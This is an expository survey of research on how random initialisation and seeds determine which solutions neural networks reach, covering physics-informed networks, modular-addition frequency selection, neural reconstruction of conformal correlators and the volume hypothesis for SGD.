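A few labels can help, just as one known value fixes the size and sign of the sine wave. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe only on labelled comparisons of numbers and used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked a safe example above a malicious one 87% of the time. None of the other methods exceeded 75% when at least 99% of their training examples were safe. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's figure was only 67%.

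## Does the random seed decide which kind of solution appears?

Several of the studies above reached different solutions from different random seeds, but most trained too few networks to measure how often each solution appears. Kollias and Matzakos (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Discovering Periodic Orbits in the Gravitational Three-Body Problem*, trained 300 networks on a problem whose solutions fall into distinct families, which makes it possible to count how often each family appears.

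Three equal masses move in a plane and attract one another by gravity. Some of their possible motions repeat forever, and researchers have catalogued thousands of families of these periodic orbits. Four appear in the results:

- In Lagrange orbits, the bodies always form an equilateral triangle.
- In Euler orbits, they always lie on a straight line.
- In Broucke–Hadjidemetriou–Hénon (BHH) orbits, one body follows a large outer loop while the other two follow smaller inner loops.
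- In the figure-eight orbit, all three bodies follow one another along the same figure-eight curve.

Each PINN takes a time as input and returns the positions of the three bodies. Its loss combines the residual of Newton's equations with the mismatch to 90 observations, which contain 20% noise. Initial positions and velocities would normally determine the orbit, but Kollias and Matzakos leave them out, so many orbits remain possible.

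### From a trained network to an orbit family

A trained network satisfies Newton's equations only approximately. Kollias and Matzakos therefore refine each result, using least squares to adjust the initial positions and velocities until the orbit returns to its starting state with an error below 10⁻⁸. They then use the distances between the bodies to identify the triangles and straight lines.

The remaining orbits need a measure that does not depend on size, because the same orbit can exist at any scale. An orbit four times as large takes eight times as long and has a quarter of the energy. If T is the period and E the energy, the quantity

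T* = T·|E|^(3/2)

stays the same, since 8 × (1/4)^(3/2) = 1. T* is 6.664 for every Lagrange orbit, 7.854 for every Euler orbit and 9.238 for the figure-eight. BHH orbits have many different values. Kollias and Matzakos call their matches "BHH-like", because a single number is not enough to identify an orbit.

A second quantity, L* = L·|E|^(1/2), where L is the angular momentum, distinguishes members of the same family. For Lagrange orbits it gives the eccentricity, which measures how elongated the bodies' paths are. In the first experiment the observations came from a Lagrange orbit with eccentricity 0.76. Even the 71 runs that ended in the Lagrange family found many different orbits, with eccentricities from 0.03 to 0.75. Refinement may account for part of this spread, because it only requires an orbit to close, and every Lagrange orbit does.

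### How often each family appeared

Kollias and Matzakos trained 100 networks in each of three conditions. The first two use the same Lagrange observations but draw the initial weights from different distributions. The third uses observations of a BHH orbit.

| Family found | Lagrange data, Glorot Uniform | Lagrange data, Glorot Normal | BHH data, Glorot Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrange | 71 | 65 | 38 |
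| Euler | 11 | 11 | 17 |
| BHH-like | 12 | 13 | 28 |
| Figure-eight | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 6 | 10 | 16 |

Only the seed changes within a column, so the seed determines which family each run finds. Comparing columns is harder, because two sets of 100 seeds would give slightly different counts even under identical conditions.

A chi-squared test measures whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. If the choice between the two Glorot distributions has no effect, the best estimate for each family is the average of the first two columns: 68 Lagrange, 11 Euler, 12.5 BHH-like and 8.5 for the rest. (The test is unreliable when expected counts are very small, so the figure-eight orbits join the "other" group.) The test statistic is

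χ² = Σ (observed − expected)²/expected.

The Lagrange counts, 71 and 65, are each 3 away from 68, so together they add 2 × 3²/68 = 0.26 to χ². The BHH-like counts add 0.04, the Euler counts add nothing and the "other" group adds 1.47, for a total of 1.775. The p-value, which is the probability of a χ² at least this large if the distribution makes no difference, is 0.620. Cramér's V converts χ² into an effect size between 0 and 1. For two groups it is √(χ²/n), where n is the total number of runs. Here it is √(1.775/200) = 0.094, a negligible effect.

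The same calculation for the two data sources, using the first and third columns, gives χ² = 22.94 and V = 0.339, a moderate effect. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about four times in 100,000. The observations therefore change how likely each outcome is, and the seed decides which one a single run reaches.

In an earlier trial with different settings, one Glorot Uniform run found an Euler orbit and one Glorot Normal run found a Lagrange orbit from the same data. The 200 runs show no sign that the distribution caused this difference, although those two runs alone could have suggested that it did.

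Kollias and Matzakos acknowledge that a p-value of 0.620 does not prove that the two distributions are equivalent. The Lagrange share differed by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to +19, so a sizeable effect could have gone undetected.

### Two distributions with the same scale

The comparison also covers only a narrow aspect of initialisation, because Glorot Uniform and Glorot Normal give the weights the same variance. Glorot Normal uses a variance of 2/(n_in + n_out). Glorot Uniform draws each weight evenly from between −a and a, where a² = 6/(n_in + n_out), so its variance, a²/3, is also 2/(n_in + n_out). Between two hidden layers of 64 neurons, as in these networks, both rules give a standard deviation of 0.125.

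The test therefore compared two shapes of distribution at the same scale. Beyond the first layer, each neuron adds up 64 weighted signals, and a sum of that many independent terms is close to normal under either rule, so we expect the two rules to behave similarly. We cannot tell from the result whether larger or smaller initial weights would favour different families.

### How much of the work did refinement do?

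The orbits in the "other" category closed after refinement but matched no catalogued family. Refinement changed the network's initial state by 57% to 69% on average, compared with 6% to 8% for Lagrange orbits and 2% to 3% for Euler orbits. Kollias and Matzakos do not count these runs as discoveries, because the orbits came mostly from the refinement rather than the network.

They do not apply this standard evenly. They present the figure-eight orbit that one network found from Lagrange data as a discovery because its T* agrees with the known value to seven digits. But refinement had changed that network's state by 55%, so although the refined orbit is the figure-eight, the network was not close to it. A separate run trained on figure-eight data led to a BHH orbit, and its published states before and after refinement differ by only about 3%. This run is better evidence that networks can find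 a family absent from their data.

The main result holds without the doubtful cases (the "other" and figure-eight runs). The comparison of data sources still gives χ² of about 17 (p ≈ 0.0002). For the two Glorot distributions, χ² falls from 1.775 to 0.17.

However, the families do not fit the observations equally well. With Lagrange data and Glorot Uniform weights, the average final loss was 0.27 for Lagrange orbits, 0.40 for BHH-like orbits and 0.48 for Euler orbits. Many runs therefore seem to have stopped at poorer local minima rather than at equally good solutions. Picking the run with the lowest loss would probably give the right family for the Lagrange data, but it could easily give the wrong one for the BHH data, because Lagrange runs averaged 0.29 there and BHH-like runs 0.50.

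### Larger initial weights change the odds

Initialisation scale does affect how often each solution appears in a problem without observations. Zou, Wang and Karniadakis (2025), in *Learning and discovering multiple solutions using physics-informed neural networks with random initialization*, studied the Bratu equation,

u″ + λeᵘ = 0, with u(0) = u(1) = 0.

For λ = 1 it has exactly two solutions, both shaped like an arch. One is 0.14 high in the middle and the other 4.09. Zou and colleagues trained 10,000 networks for each of seven initial distributions and counted those whose output at the midpoint exceeded 3. These are the results for two hidden layers of 50 neurons, in order of standard deviation:

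| Standard deviation of initial weights | Shape of distribution | Share above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Normal | 0.0% |
| 0.58 | Uniform | 0.1% |
| 1.00 | Normal | 6.2% |
| 1.15 | Uniform | 10.9% |
| 1.44 | Uniform | 17.9% |
| 1.50 | Normal | 18.6% |
| 1.73 | Uniform | 24.0% |

The share rises with the standard deviation, and the uniform and normal draws fall on the same curve. The order is the same for a deeper and a wider network. This fits the three-body result, where changing only the distribution's shape made no detectable difference. Kollias and Matzakos instead suggest that initialisation mattered less in their experiment because their loss included observations. That may also be true, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations because they did not vary the scale.

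A network with small initial weights starts as a function close to zero, which is much nearer the lower arch than the upper one. Glorot initialisation would give the weights between the hidden layers a standard deviation of only 0.14, so the network would probably almost never reach the upper solution. Networks with large initial weights trained slowly and got stuck more often, so some outputs above 3 may come from unfinished runs rather than from the upper solution.

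Larger random initial values also led networks to more solutions of a reaction–diffusion equation, which describes a substance that spreads and reacts. Zou and colleagues built the equation around one known solution, sin³(6x), and trained 1,000 networks at each scale. They found two solutions when the initial values had a standard deviation of 0.2, eight at 0.5 and eleven at 1. A conventional solver, started from one network of each kind, confirmed that all eleven satisfy the equation to within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

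These counts are lower limits, because a solution that appears on average in one run out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 runs.

As in the three-body study, the solver used for the final step can affect which solutions remain. In a simulation of fluid in a square box with a moving lid, five trained networks gave three types of flow, one of them unstable. A solver for steady flow kept all three types. With a solver that followed the flow through time, small errors grew until the unstable flow changed into a stable one. PINN training does not follow the fluid's motion, so it can end at flows that would not last in a real fluid.

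### Searching without relying on chance

Many runs from random starts lead to solutions already found. Besides using the repulsion penalties described earlier, researchers have tried constructing the starts deliberately. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical randomized neural networks for efficiently and accurately finding multiple solutions*, use networks whose hidden weights stay at their random initial values, so only the output weights need to be found. They evaluate the hidden neurons at sample points, arrange the values in a matrix and use its singular value decomposition to choose search directions. They then construct candidate starts along these directions.

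A conventional solver starts from each candidate and looks for a solution, using deflation, which modifies the problem to steer the solver away from solutions it has already found. A version that works through a hierarchy of networks reached relative errors of 10⁻¹⁶ in the best case and cut the computation required to less than 8%. The seed still determines the hidden neurons, but a systematic search replaces the random choice of starting points. As Hu and colleagues point out, theory rarely establishes how many solutions such an equation has, so the search cannot show that it has found them all.

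Another approach trains one network to represent several solutions. In *HomPINNs* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2023), the network has several outputs, each of which must satisfy the equation. The observations come from different solutions, but they have no labels showing which solution each came from. The loss compares each observation only with the nearest output, so training groups the observations by solution while fitting them.

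### Different weights behind the same function

Different seeds can also produce the same function with very different weights. Ganguly, Ansumali and Succi (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks as Discrete Dynamical Systems*, trained ten PINNs on each of three problems, changing only the random initial weights. On the viscous Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, all ten networks found the correct solution, with average errors between 0.00189 and 0.00192.

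The runs' weights were nearly unrelated. Ganguly and colleagues treated the weights between two hidden layers as one long vector and computed the cosine similarity between runs, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the pair of runs they report, the similarity was within 0.02 of zero for every such vector.

The weights could look this unrelated even if the networks compute the solution in the same way, because reordering the neurons in each layer can make weights look just as unrelated without changing the function. Reordering does not affect singular values, which were similar across the runs. A stronger test would match corresponding neurons before comparing weights.

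Networks trained from different seeds can also agree on a wrong answer. Without viscosity, the Burgers equation develops a sharp shock, and all ten networks gave nearly the same wrong solution. On the Eikonal equation, which describes travel times, the seed determined whether training worked. Nine networks succeeded, while the tenth had an average error at least 1,000 times larger than any of the others. With only ten runs, however, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

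### Which frequency does a neuron learn?

In modular addition, researchers can trace part of a network's internal solution back to its initial weights. Addition modulo 23 works like a clock with 23 hours, so 20 + 5 gives 2. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on all 529 pairs of numbers. Because these pairs are every possible question, any two networks that learn them perfectly must give the same answers, so the seed can only affect how the networks compute those answers.

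Each hidden neuron has one input weight for each of the 23 numbers and one output weight for each of the 23 answers. After training, both sets of weights follow a cosine wave around the clock. There are 11 possible frequencies, and each neuron uses just one. Before training, its random weights are a mixture of all 11.

He and colleagues explain how one frequency takes over by analysing a network that squares its hidden signals and starts from small weights. For one neuron and one frequency, let α and β be the sizes of the input and output waves, and let φ and ψ be their phases, or how far each wave is shifted. Squaring a cosine doubles its phase, so the neuron helps most when ψ = 2φ, and D = 2φ − ψ measures the misalignment. Early in training, α grows at a rate proportional to 2αβ·cos D and β at a rate proportional to α²·cos D, while D moves towards zero.

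A larger wave therefore grows faster even relative to its own size. Suppose two frequencies are already aligned, with β = α/√2 for both, and that α starts at 0.010 for one and 0.012 for the other. By the time the larger has grown 100-fold, to 1.2, the smaller has reached only about 0.057, so the ratio between them has risen from 1.2 to about 21. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would have stayed at 1.2. A frequency that starts larger can still lose if it is badly misaligned, because it grows slowly, or even shrinks, until its phases turn towards alignment.

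He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism. They prove that the frequency with the largest initial size and smallest misalignment comes to dominate within each neuron, and they observe the same pattern in simulations.

The network as a whole depends much less on the seed. All 11 frequencies appeared among the 512 neurons, with phases spread almost evenly, so the neurons' individual errors largely cancelled. If each neuron's frequency were chosen independently and with equal odds, each frequency would have about a 10⁻²¹ chance of being absent. With only 20 neurons, that chance would be 15%, so one or two frequencies would typically be missing and the seed would determine which ones.

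Missing frequencies could affect the answers, because a neuron with frequency k responds to the pair x and y with a strength proportional to

cos²(πk(x − y)/23).

Zhong and colleagues identified this weakness in 2023, according to He and colleagues. For two numbers that are 11 apart, a neuron with frequency 1 has 0.5% of its full strength, while one with frequency 2 has 98%. In a narrow network, the seed could therefore affect which sums are hardest to get right.

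Weight decay does not undo the selection within each neuron. He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay, and it grokked. During memorisation, every frequency in each neuron grew at its own pace. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies while the leading one continued to grow. Most of the random mixture in the initial weights disappeared, but that mixture had already determined which frequency each neuron would keep.

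## Can a preference for smooth functions recover the right solution?

Networks trained from different seeds can reach nearly the same solution even when a problem has infinitely many, and that solution can be close to the right one. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found this with an equation from theoretical physics in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*. In their test cases, small networks usually came within a few percent of the solution that belongs to an actual physical theory. The researchers attribute this to spectral bias, the preference for slowly varying functions.

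### An equation that relates z to 1 − z

A correlator describes how strongly quantities at different points are related. In the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, these quantities can be the spins. At the temperature where the magnet loses its magnetism, the pattern of spins looks the same at every scale, and physicists describe it with a conformal field theory. For four points on a line, the symmetries of such a theory reduce the correlator to a function G(z), where z lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the spacing of the points.

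Swapping two of the points turns z into 1 − z but leaves the physical situation unchanged. G must therefore satisfy the crossing equation,

G(z) = (z/(1 − z))^(2Δ) · G(1 − z),

where the scaling dimension Δ sets how fast correlations fade with distance. Multiplying both sides by (1 − z)^(2Δ) gives a simpler form of the same condition: the product S(z) = (1 − z)^(2Δ)·G(z) must be symmetric about z = ½.

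For the spins of the two-dimensional Ising model, Δ is 1/8 and the exact correlator is (1 − z)^(−1/4), so S(z) = 1 everywhere. Adding any symmetric function to S gives another solution. Ghosh and colleagues use the family

b(z) = a·[z(1 − z)]²·[z(1 − z) − 0.21],

written here for a correlator whose value at z = 0.3 is given. Since 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, b is zero at z = 0.3 for every a, and it is too small near z = 0 to change the leading behaviour there. With a = 100, G(½) rises from 1.19 to 1.49. The crossing equation still holds exactly at every z.

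### What the networks are given

Each network gets three pieces of information about the correlator:

- the scaling dimension Δ
- its leading behaviour near z = 0, which is usually 1 plus an unknown multiple of a known power, z^δ
- its value at one point, the anchor, usually at z = 0.3.

The network supplies only the function N(z) in

G(z) = 1 + z^δ·(1 − z)^(−2Δ)·N(z).

The network has two or three hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons, with tanh or GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) as the activation. The loss is the average squared violation of the crossing equation at 200 to 400 points, measured relative to the size of the equation's terms, plus a penalty for missing the anchor. Ghosh and colleagues trained 100 networks from different random starts on each problem, using Adam and a very weak weight decay of 10⁻⁶.

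In a companion letter, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Reveal a Universal Bias in Conformal Correlators*, report the largest error of the average prediction and the largest relative standard deviation across the runs:

| Correlator | Largest error | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|
| Contact diagram, one dimension | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| One-loop diagram, one dimension | 0.6% | 0.4% |
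| Lee–Yang model, two dimensions | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Ising spins, three dimensions | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| Ising energy, three dimensions | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Supersymmetric gauge theory, four dimensions | 0.8% | 1.7% |

No exact formula exists for the three-dimensional Ising model, so the errors in those two rows are differences from a truncated series, which also supplied the anchor. For the energy correlator at z = ½, the series gives 3.927 and the networks give 3.987 ± 0.027. A separate simulation method, the fuzzy sphere, gives 4.04 or 4.08, depending on how the energy is represented. The networks' value lies between those from the other two methods, so this comparison cannot show that it is accurate to better than a percent or two.

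### Spread and accuracy

Runs can agree closely with one another and still be inaccurate. The contact diagram, which describes the simplest interaction between particles in a curved space, has an exact formula that gives −1.3863 at z = ½. The networks average −1.3842 there with a standard deviation of 0.0006, so the error is 3.5 standard deviations. Training more networks would determine their average more precisely but would not bring it closer to the correct value.

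The spread across the 100 networks measures only the effect of random initialisation. All of them use the same anchor, prefactor, activation and optimiser, so an error from any of these appears in every run.

The formula for very wide networks may explain why the runs agree. The part of the starting function that remains after training must satisfy the symmetry and be zero at the anchor. A small network with smooth activations probably starts as an almost straight line between 0 and 1, so little of its starting function can remain.

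The error measure can also make errors look small. Ghosh and colleagues divide each error by 1 plus the size of the exact value, which prevents division by zero but hides errors in small quantities. In one test, on the Wilson–Fisher theory, which physicists expand in powers of a small number, the exact second-order correction at z = ½ is −0.0240, and the networks give −0.0262 ± 0.0002. This error is 9% of the correct value and about ten times the spread, but only 0.2% by their measure.

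Agreement among the networks is hardest to interpret when the correct answer is unknown. For the energy correlator of the three-dimensional Ising model at finite temperature, the networks give 21.7 ± 0.3 at the midpoint, while an analytic approximation gives 28.3 and a simulation gives 16.4. The ±0.3 does not include the uncertainty of about 20% in the estimated coefficient used for the anchor.

### How much do the anchor and prefactor contribute?

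A much cruder method can do well on some of these problems. For z up to ½, it sets N(z) to a constant chosen to match the anchor, and it computes the rest of the curve from the crossing equation. For the two-dimensional Ising spins, this gives 1.169 at the midpoint, where the correct value is 1.189. By the measure above, the error is 0.9% there and smaller everywhere else.

Ghosh and colleagues discarded 57 of the 100 runs for high training loss. The remaining trained networks gave 1.194 ± 0.006 and also stayed within 1%. Most of the accuracy here comes from the supplied information.

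The networks improve on the constant-N method much more for a free boson, a particle that does not interact, with Δ = 1.618. At the midpoint, the constant-N method gives 2.315 instead of 2.106, an error of about 7%, while the networks' error is about 0.5%.

This boson is also one of three problems with the same equation, prefactor and leading term, which differ only in the anchor:

| Correlator | Anchor, G(0.3) | Exact G(½) | Networks' G(½) |
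|---|---|---|---|
| Free boson | 1.0848 | 2.106 | 2.120 ± 0.002 |
| Free fermion | 1.0441 | 1.894 | 1.879 ± 0.003 |
| Free field at finite temperature | 1.0805 | 2.076 | 2.097 ± 0.002 |

Ghosh and colleagues say that the networks can distinguish the boson from the finite-temperature field using the anchor alone. However, the prediction for the finite-temperature field, 2.097, is closer to the boson's exact value than to that field's own exact value.

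The three predictions also fit the kernel theory. The crossing equation and the anchor condition are linear in N, so a method that selects the solution with the smallest kernel norm should give a midpoint value that varies linearly with the anchor. The finite-temperature anchor lies 10.5% of the way from the boson anchor to the fermion anchor. Interpolating by the same fraction between the midpoint values predicted for the boson and the fermion gives 2.095, and the networks gave 2.097 for the finite-temperature case.

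The exact values do not lie on a straight line. The same calculation with the correct boson and fermion values gives 2.084 for the finite-temperature field instead of 2.076. A method that is linear in the anchor therefore cannot be exactly right for all three, although it can come close. Given the slope, an error of 0.001 in the anchor would shift the midpoint by 0.006, which is three times the spread for the boson.

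The prefactor also affects the result, because the preference for smoothness applies to N(z) and not to the correlator itself. Ghosh and colleagues reconstructed the second-order Wilson–Fisher correction with and without an overall factor of z². On the same scale, the two versions give −0.105 and −0.098 at the midpoint, where the correct value is −0.096. The version without z² gave the wrong slope near zero until they supplied more of the known logarithms explicitly and changed the prefactor.

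### Is the right solution the smoothest one?

If smoothness explains the results, a less smooth activation should make them worse. Ghosh and colleagues report that ReLU networks produced rougher, less accurate functions, but they give no figures. They also argue from the theory of minimum kernel norms, which strictly applies to very wide networks trained by gradient descent, not to narrow ones trained with Adam.

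They then measured smoothness without networks, using H = G − 1. The plain measure takes every pair of points between 0 and ½, squares the difference in H, divides it by the squared distance and adds up the results. A weighted measure gives some pairs more importance, based on how correlators behave in the complex plane. Lower scores mean smoother functions. For a free boson with Δ = 0.8, deformed by a multiple a of a symmetric polynomial, the scores are:

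| Deformation a | Plain measure | Weighted measure |
|---|---|---|
| −500 | 7.52 | 0.787 |
| −100 | 2.04 | 0.217 |
| 0 (physical) | 2.27 | 0.180 |
| 100 | 3.14 | 0.187 |
| 500 | 13.01 | 0.636 |

The physical correlator is smoother than the strongly deformed ones, but the solution with a = −100 has a lower score on the plain measure. Both scores are quadratic in a, so we can calculate from the table that the plain score is lowest at about a = −86 and the weighted score at about a = 35. In a two-dimensional theory with several kinds of operator, the solution with a = −10 scores lower than the physical one on both measures. The lowest possible plain score in that theory is about 29% below the physical correlator's.

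Mixtures of correlators are a harder test, because a weighted combination of physical solutions can satisfy the same equation and have the same leading power and anchor without belonging to any theory. A free boson was smoother than one such mixture by the two pairwise measures, but less smooth by a measure based on polynomial coefficients. Networks trained at the scaling dimension of another such mixture ended close to the boson.

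In these results, physical correlators seem to lie near the smooth end of the solution set, and the solutions with the best scores often differ from them by only a few percent. This is weaker than the claim Ghosh and colleagues make in places, that physical correlators are the smoothest solutions with the given inputs. They acknowledge that it is still an open question whether some measure is lowest exactly at the physical correlators.

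### Smoothness needs a strength

Replacing the network with polynomials makes the preference explicit. Ghosh and colleagues wrote N(z) as a sum of 20 Chebyshev polynomials, a standard set of increasingly wavy curves, and fitted the coefficients cₙ by least squares with the penalty

λ Σ μ²ⁿ·cₙ².

The number μ sets how quickly the penalty grows with waviness. With μ = 1.2285, the fits were reasonable for the Ising spins in two and three dimensions but poor for a free boson with Δ = ¼ and for the Lee–Yang model. Very accurate fits for the Ising model needed μ = 1.6 in two dimensions and μ = 5 in three.

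The penalty on a degree-10 term is about 60 times that on a constant of the same size when μ = 1.2285, 12,000 times when μ = 1.6 and 10¹⁴ times when μ = 5. A general preference for smoothness therefore does not determine the answer on its own, and Ghosh and colleagues know of no way to choose the best μ without knowing the correlator.

The Ising fits used no anchor, so for some correlators a well-chosen penalty can replace it.

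The networks needed less adjustment, as their architecture and training settings changed little between problems. This is the best evidence that their built-in preference suits correlators unusually well. But the prefactors, the position of the anchor and the rule for discarding runs varied.

### When most runs agree on the wrong answer

*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators II* (Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues, July 2026) applied the same method to partition functions, which summarise the energy levels of a system. Most reconstructions were again accurate to within about a percent, but the errors could exceed the spread. For the two-dimensional Ising model, for example, the networks gave 0.8661 ± 0.0010 at the midpoint, where the correct value is 0.8630.

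For one theory with a symmetry called su(2), the predictions instead formed two separate peaks, only one of which was near the correct value. Of 1,000 runs, 92 stopped early because their loss had not improved for 5,000 epochs, and almost all of these were in the correct peak. The other 908 continued to the limit of 200,000 epochs and clustered around the wrong value. The 92 runs averaged 0.841 ± 0.014, close to the correct 0.838.

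Ghosh and colleagues already knew which of the two peaks was correct when they found the early-stopping rule by looking for features that distinguished them. The same rule kept 184 of 1,000 runs in a related theory that also produced two peaks, so it may be useful more widely. Without an exact answer, however, a researcher would have had good reason to trust the larger, wrong peak. These runs are also an exception to the claim that the networks reliably select the physical solution.

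A wrong anchor may be just as hard to notice, because the method always returns a curve. Extremely large false anchors led to a high training loss, but Ghosh and colleagues say they cannot yet reject unphysical inputs in general.

### Adding dispersion relations

More physical information can reduce the number of solutions, so the choice among them depends less on smoothness. One source of such information is a dispersion relation, which reconstructs a function from its jumps across certain lines in the complex plane. *Deep Finite Temperature Bootstrap* (Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues, 2025) combined dispersion relations with neural networks to study correlators at finite temperature, and it inspired the anchored networks.

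These correlators are infinite sums of terms labelled by spin and scaling dimension. The usual approximation keeps a finite number of terms and finds their coefficients by linear regression. Niarchos and colleagues point out that this gives a single answer even when the original equation is underdetermined. They instead use a dispersion relation for the high-spin terms. For each low spin, a network represents the remaining infinite sum as an unknown function of distance, called a tail.

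Niarchos and Papageorgakis (2026), in *Neural Networks, Dispersion Relations and the Thermal Bootstrap*, reviewed this method in May 2026 and compared it with the anchored networks. One test recovers a combination of two coefficients in a free theory, for which the exact value is 15.060. Using the exact tails in the approximate equation gives 15.063, so the approximation itself costs little accuracy. They then trained networks to find the tails from 1,000 random starts and kept the ten runs with the lowest loss:

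| Tail values supplied at an intermediate distance | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 13.29 ± 2.82 |
| Correct values | 15.065 ± 0.029 |
| Deliberately wrong values | 28.78 ± 4.08 |

The training loss was similar for the correct and wrong tail values, so it could not reveal the mistake. The mistake was detectable from the spread, which was about 140 times larger with the wrong values. Even with the dispersion relation, the networks gave a precise answer only when the tail values were correct.

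Niarchos and Papageorgakis used this contrast to study a theory related to gravity, for which they did not have the correct tail values. They let the tails differ from those of the free theory by up to a chosen percentage, and looked for the percentage at which the runs agreed best. That percentage was about 20%, and it gave 9.37 ± 0.44 for the same combination of coefficients. Two other calculations give about 7.7, which differs from this result by nearly four times the spread.

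They attribute the difference to errors in their current implementation, including its approximate treatment of the jumps and its choice of percentage. They propose combining dispersion relations with anchored networks, but have not yet tested this.

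## Are trained solutions the ones that random weights would most often give?

Networks trained from different seeds may agree because most of the weight settings that fit the data compute similar functions. If so, drawing random weights until some fit the data would give much the same solutions as gradient descent. According to the volume hypothesis, the probability that training finds a function is roughly proportional to the share of weight space that computes it. The solution would then depend mostly on the architecture, and the path of training would matter much less than it does in the theories of implicit bias above.

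### Three probabilities for each function

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, study the map that takes each weight setting to the function it computes. Some functions have far more weight settings than others. To compare this map with training, we need three probabilities:

- The prior, P(f), is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f.
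- The posterior, P(f|S), is the probability of f among random draws that fit the training set S without error. It equals P(f)/P(S) if f fits S and zero otherwise, where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit.
- The training frequency, P_SGD(f|S), is the share of training runs that end at f, among runs from random initial weights that reach zero error.

The volume hypothesis states that the training frequency is close to the posterior.

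A single neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b are independent standard normal numbers, each of the two constant functions has a prior probability of 27.7%, compared with 4.8% for the function that copies x₂ and 1.5% for the one that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. No weights make the neuron output 1 exactly when the inputs differ, because that function requires a hidden layer.

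Now suppose the training set says that the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0) both have label 0. Four of the neuron's functions fit:

| Function | Prior | Posterior | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 27.7% | 74% | 84% |
| x₂ | 4.8% | 13% | 16% |
| x₂ and not x₁ | 3.5% | 9% | 0% |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1.5% | 4% | 0% |

The last column shows the results of gradient descent on the squared error, with a target of −1 for label 0. Every run ends with b = −1 and w₁ = 0, while w₂ keeps its starting value because x₂ is zero in both examples. The neuron then always outputs 0 if w₂ is below 1, and outputs x₂ otherwise. The same function is most common under gradient descent and random sampling here, but gradient descent never produces two of the four functions.

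The initialisation scale affects only how often training finds each function. Halving the starting weights raises the constant function's share of the runs from 84% to 98%, and doubling them lowers it to 69%. The constant function's posterior probability stays at 74%, because multiplying all three weights by a positive number never changes the sign of the sum.

### Random networks tend to be simple

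Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the prior for a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons. A function of seven binary inputs is a list of 128 binary outputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. If all of them were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly all give different functions.

In the experiment, the same functions kept recurring. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7r), so the most common one appeared about 1% of the time. If this formula holds for all the functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but the sample could confirm the formula only for the most common functions.

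The common functions were all simple by a measure called Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when a list of outputs consists of repeated patterns. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. The bound prevents complex functions from being common, but it doesn't prove that simple ones are. To connect the prior to training, they also had to assume that SGD samples the weight settings with zero error almost uniformly.

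### A million training runs

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons a million times on the same 10,000 handwritten digits, labelled as odd or even. They identified each trained function by its answers on 100 test images, which can distinguish about 10³⁰ functions.

Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues approximated the posterior with the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide random networks, and drew a million functions from it. The training runs and the posterior draws had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the runs and 99.96% of the draws. A function's probability under SGD was typically within a factor of ten of its posterior probability. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD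 and 1.61% for the posterior. The match was also good, though sometimes looser, for film reviews, radar measurements and images of clothing, and for other optimisers such as Adam.

The agreement between SGD and the posterior is less remarkable than the number of possible functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates of individual images gave accurate estimates of the functions' probabilities. The match therefore mostly means that SGD and the posterior tend to misclassify the same images. This is still evidence of a shared preference, although it only requires them to agree on about 100 error rates.

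The neural tangent kernel matched SGD less well. About a third of the SGD runs found functions that never appeared in ten million samples from the kernel's predictions. Mingard and colleagues suggest this may be because the kernel theory assumes tiny steps. If so, finite steps might bring training closer to the posterior, which wide networks trained as the theory assumes do not generally sample.

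### Guess and check

In 2023, Chiang and colleagues tested the hypothesis with real random networks. Their guess-and-check method draws random weights until the network classifies every training example correctly. With two classes, if networks answered at random, the method would need about 2ⁿ draws to fit n examples, or 65,536 draws for 16 examples and over four billion for 32. It therefore works only with very small training sets. They concluded that, at similar training losses, the networks found this way predicted new data about as well as those trained with SGD.

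Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attribute this result to a poor initialisation. They produced 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the 2023 study, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check stayed about the same.

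Large initial weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero once SGD has classified every training image correctly, and training almost stops. Guess and check is unaffected because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks does not change their classifications, as with the single neuron.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, yet further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. With so few training images, the solutions that predict well must occupy only a small part of the weight space that fits those images.

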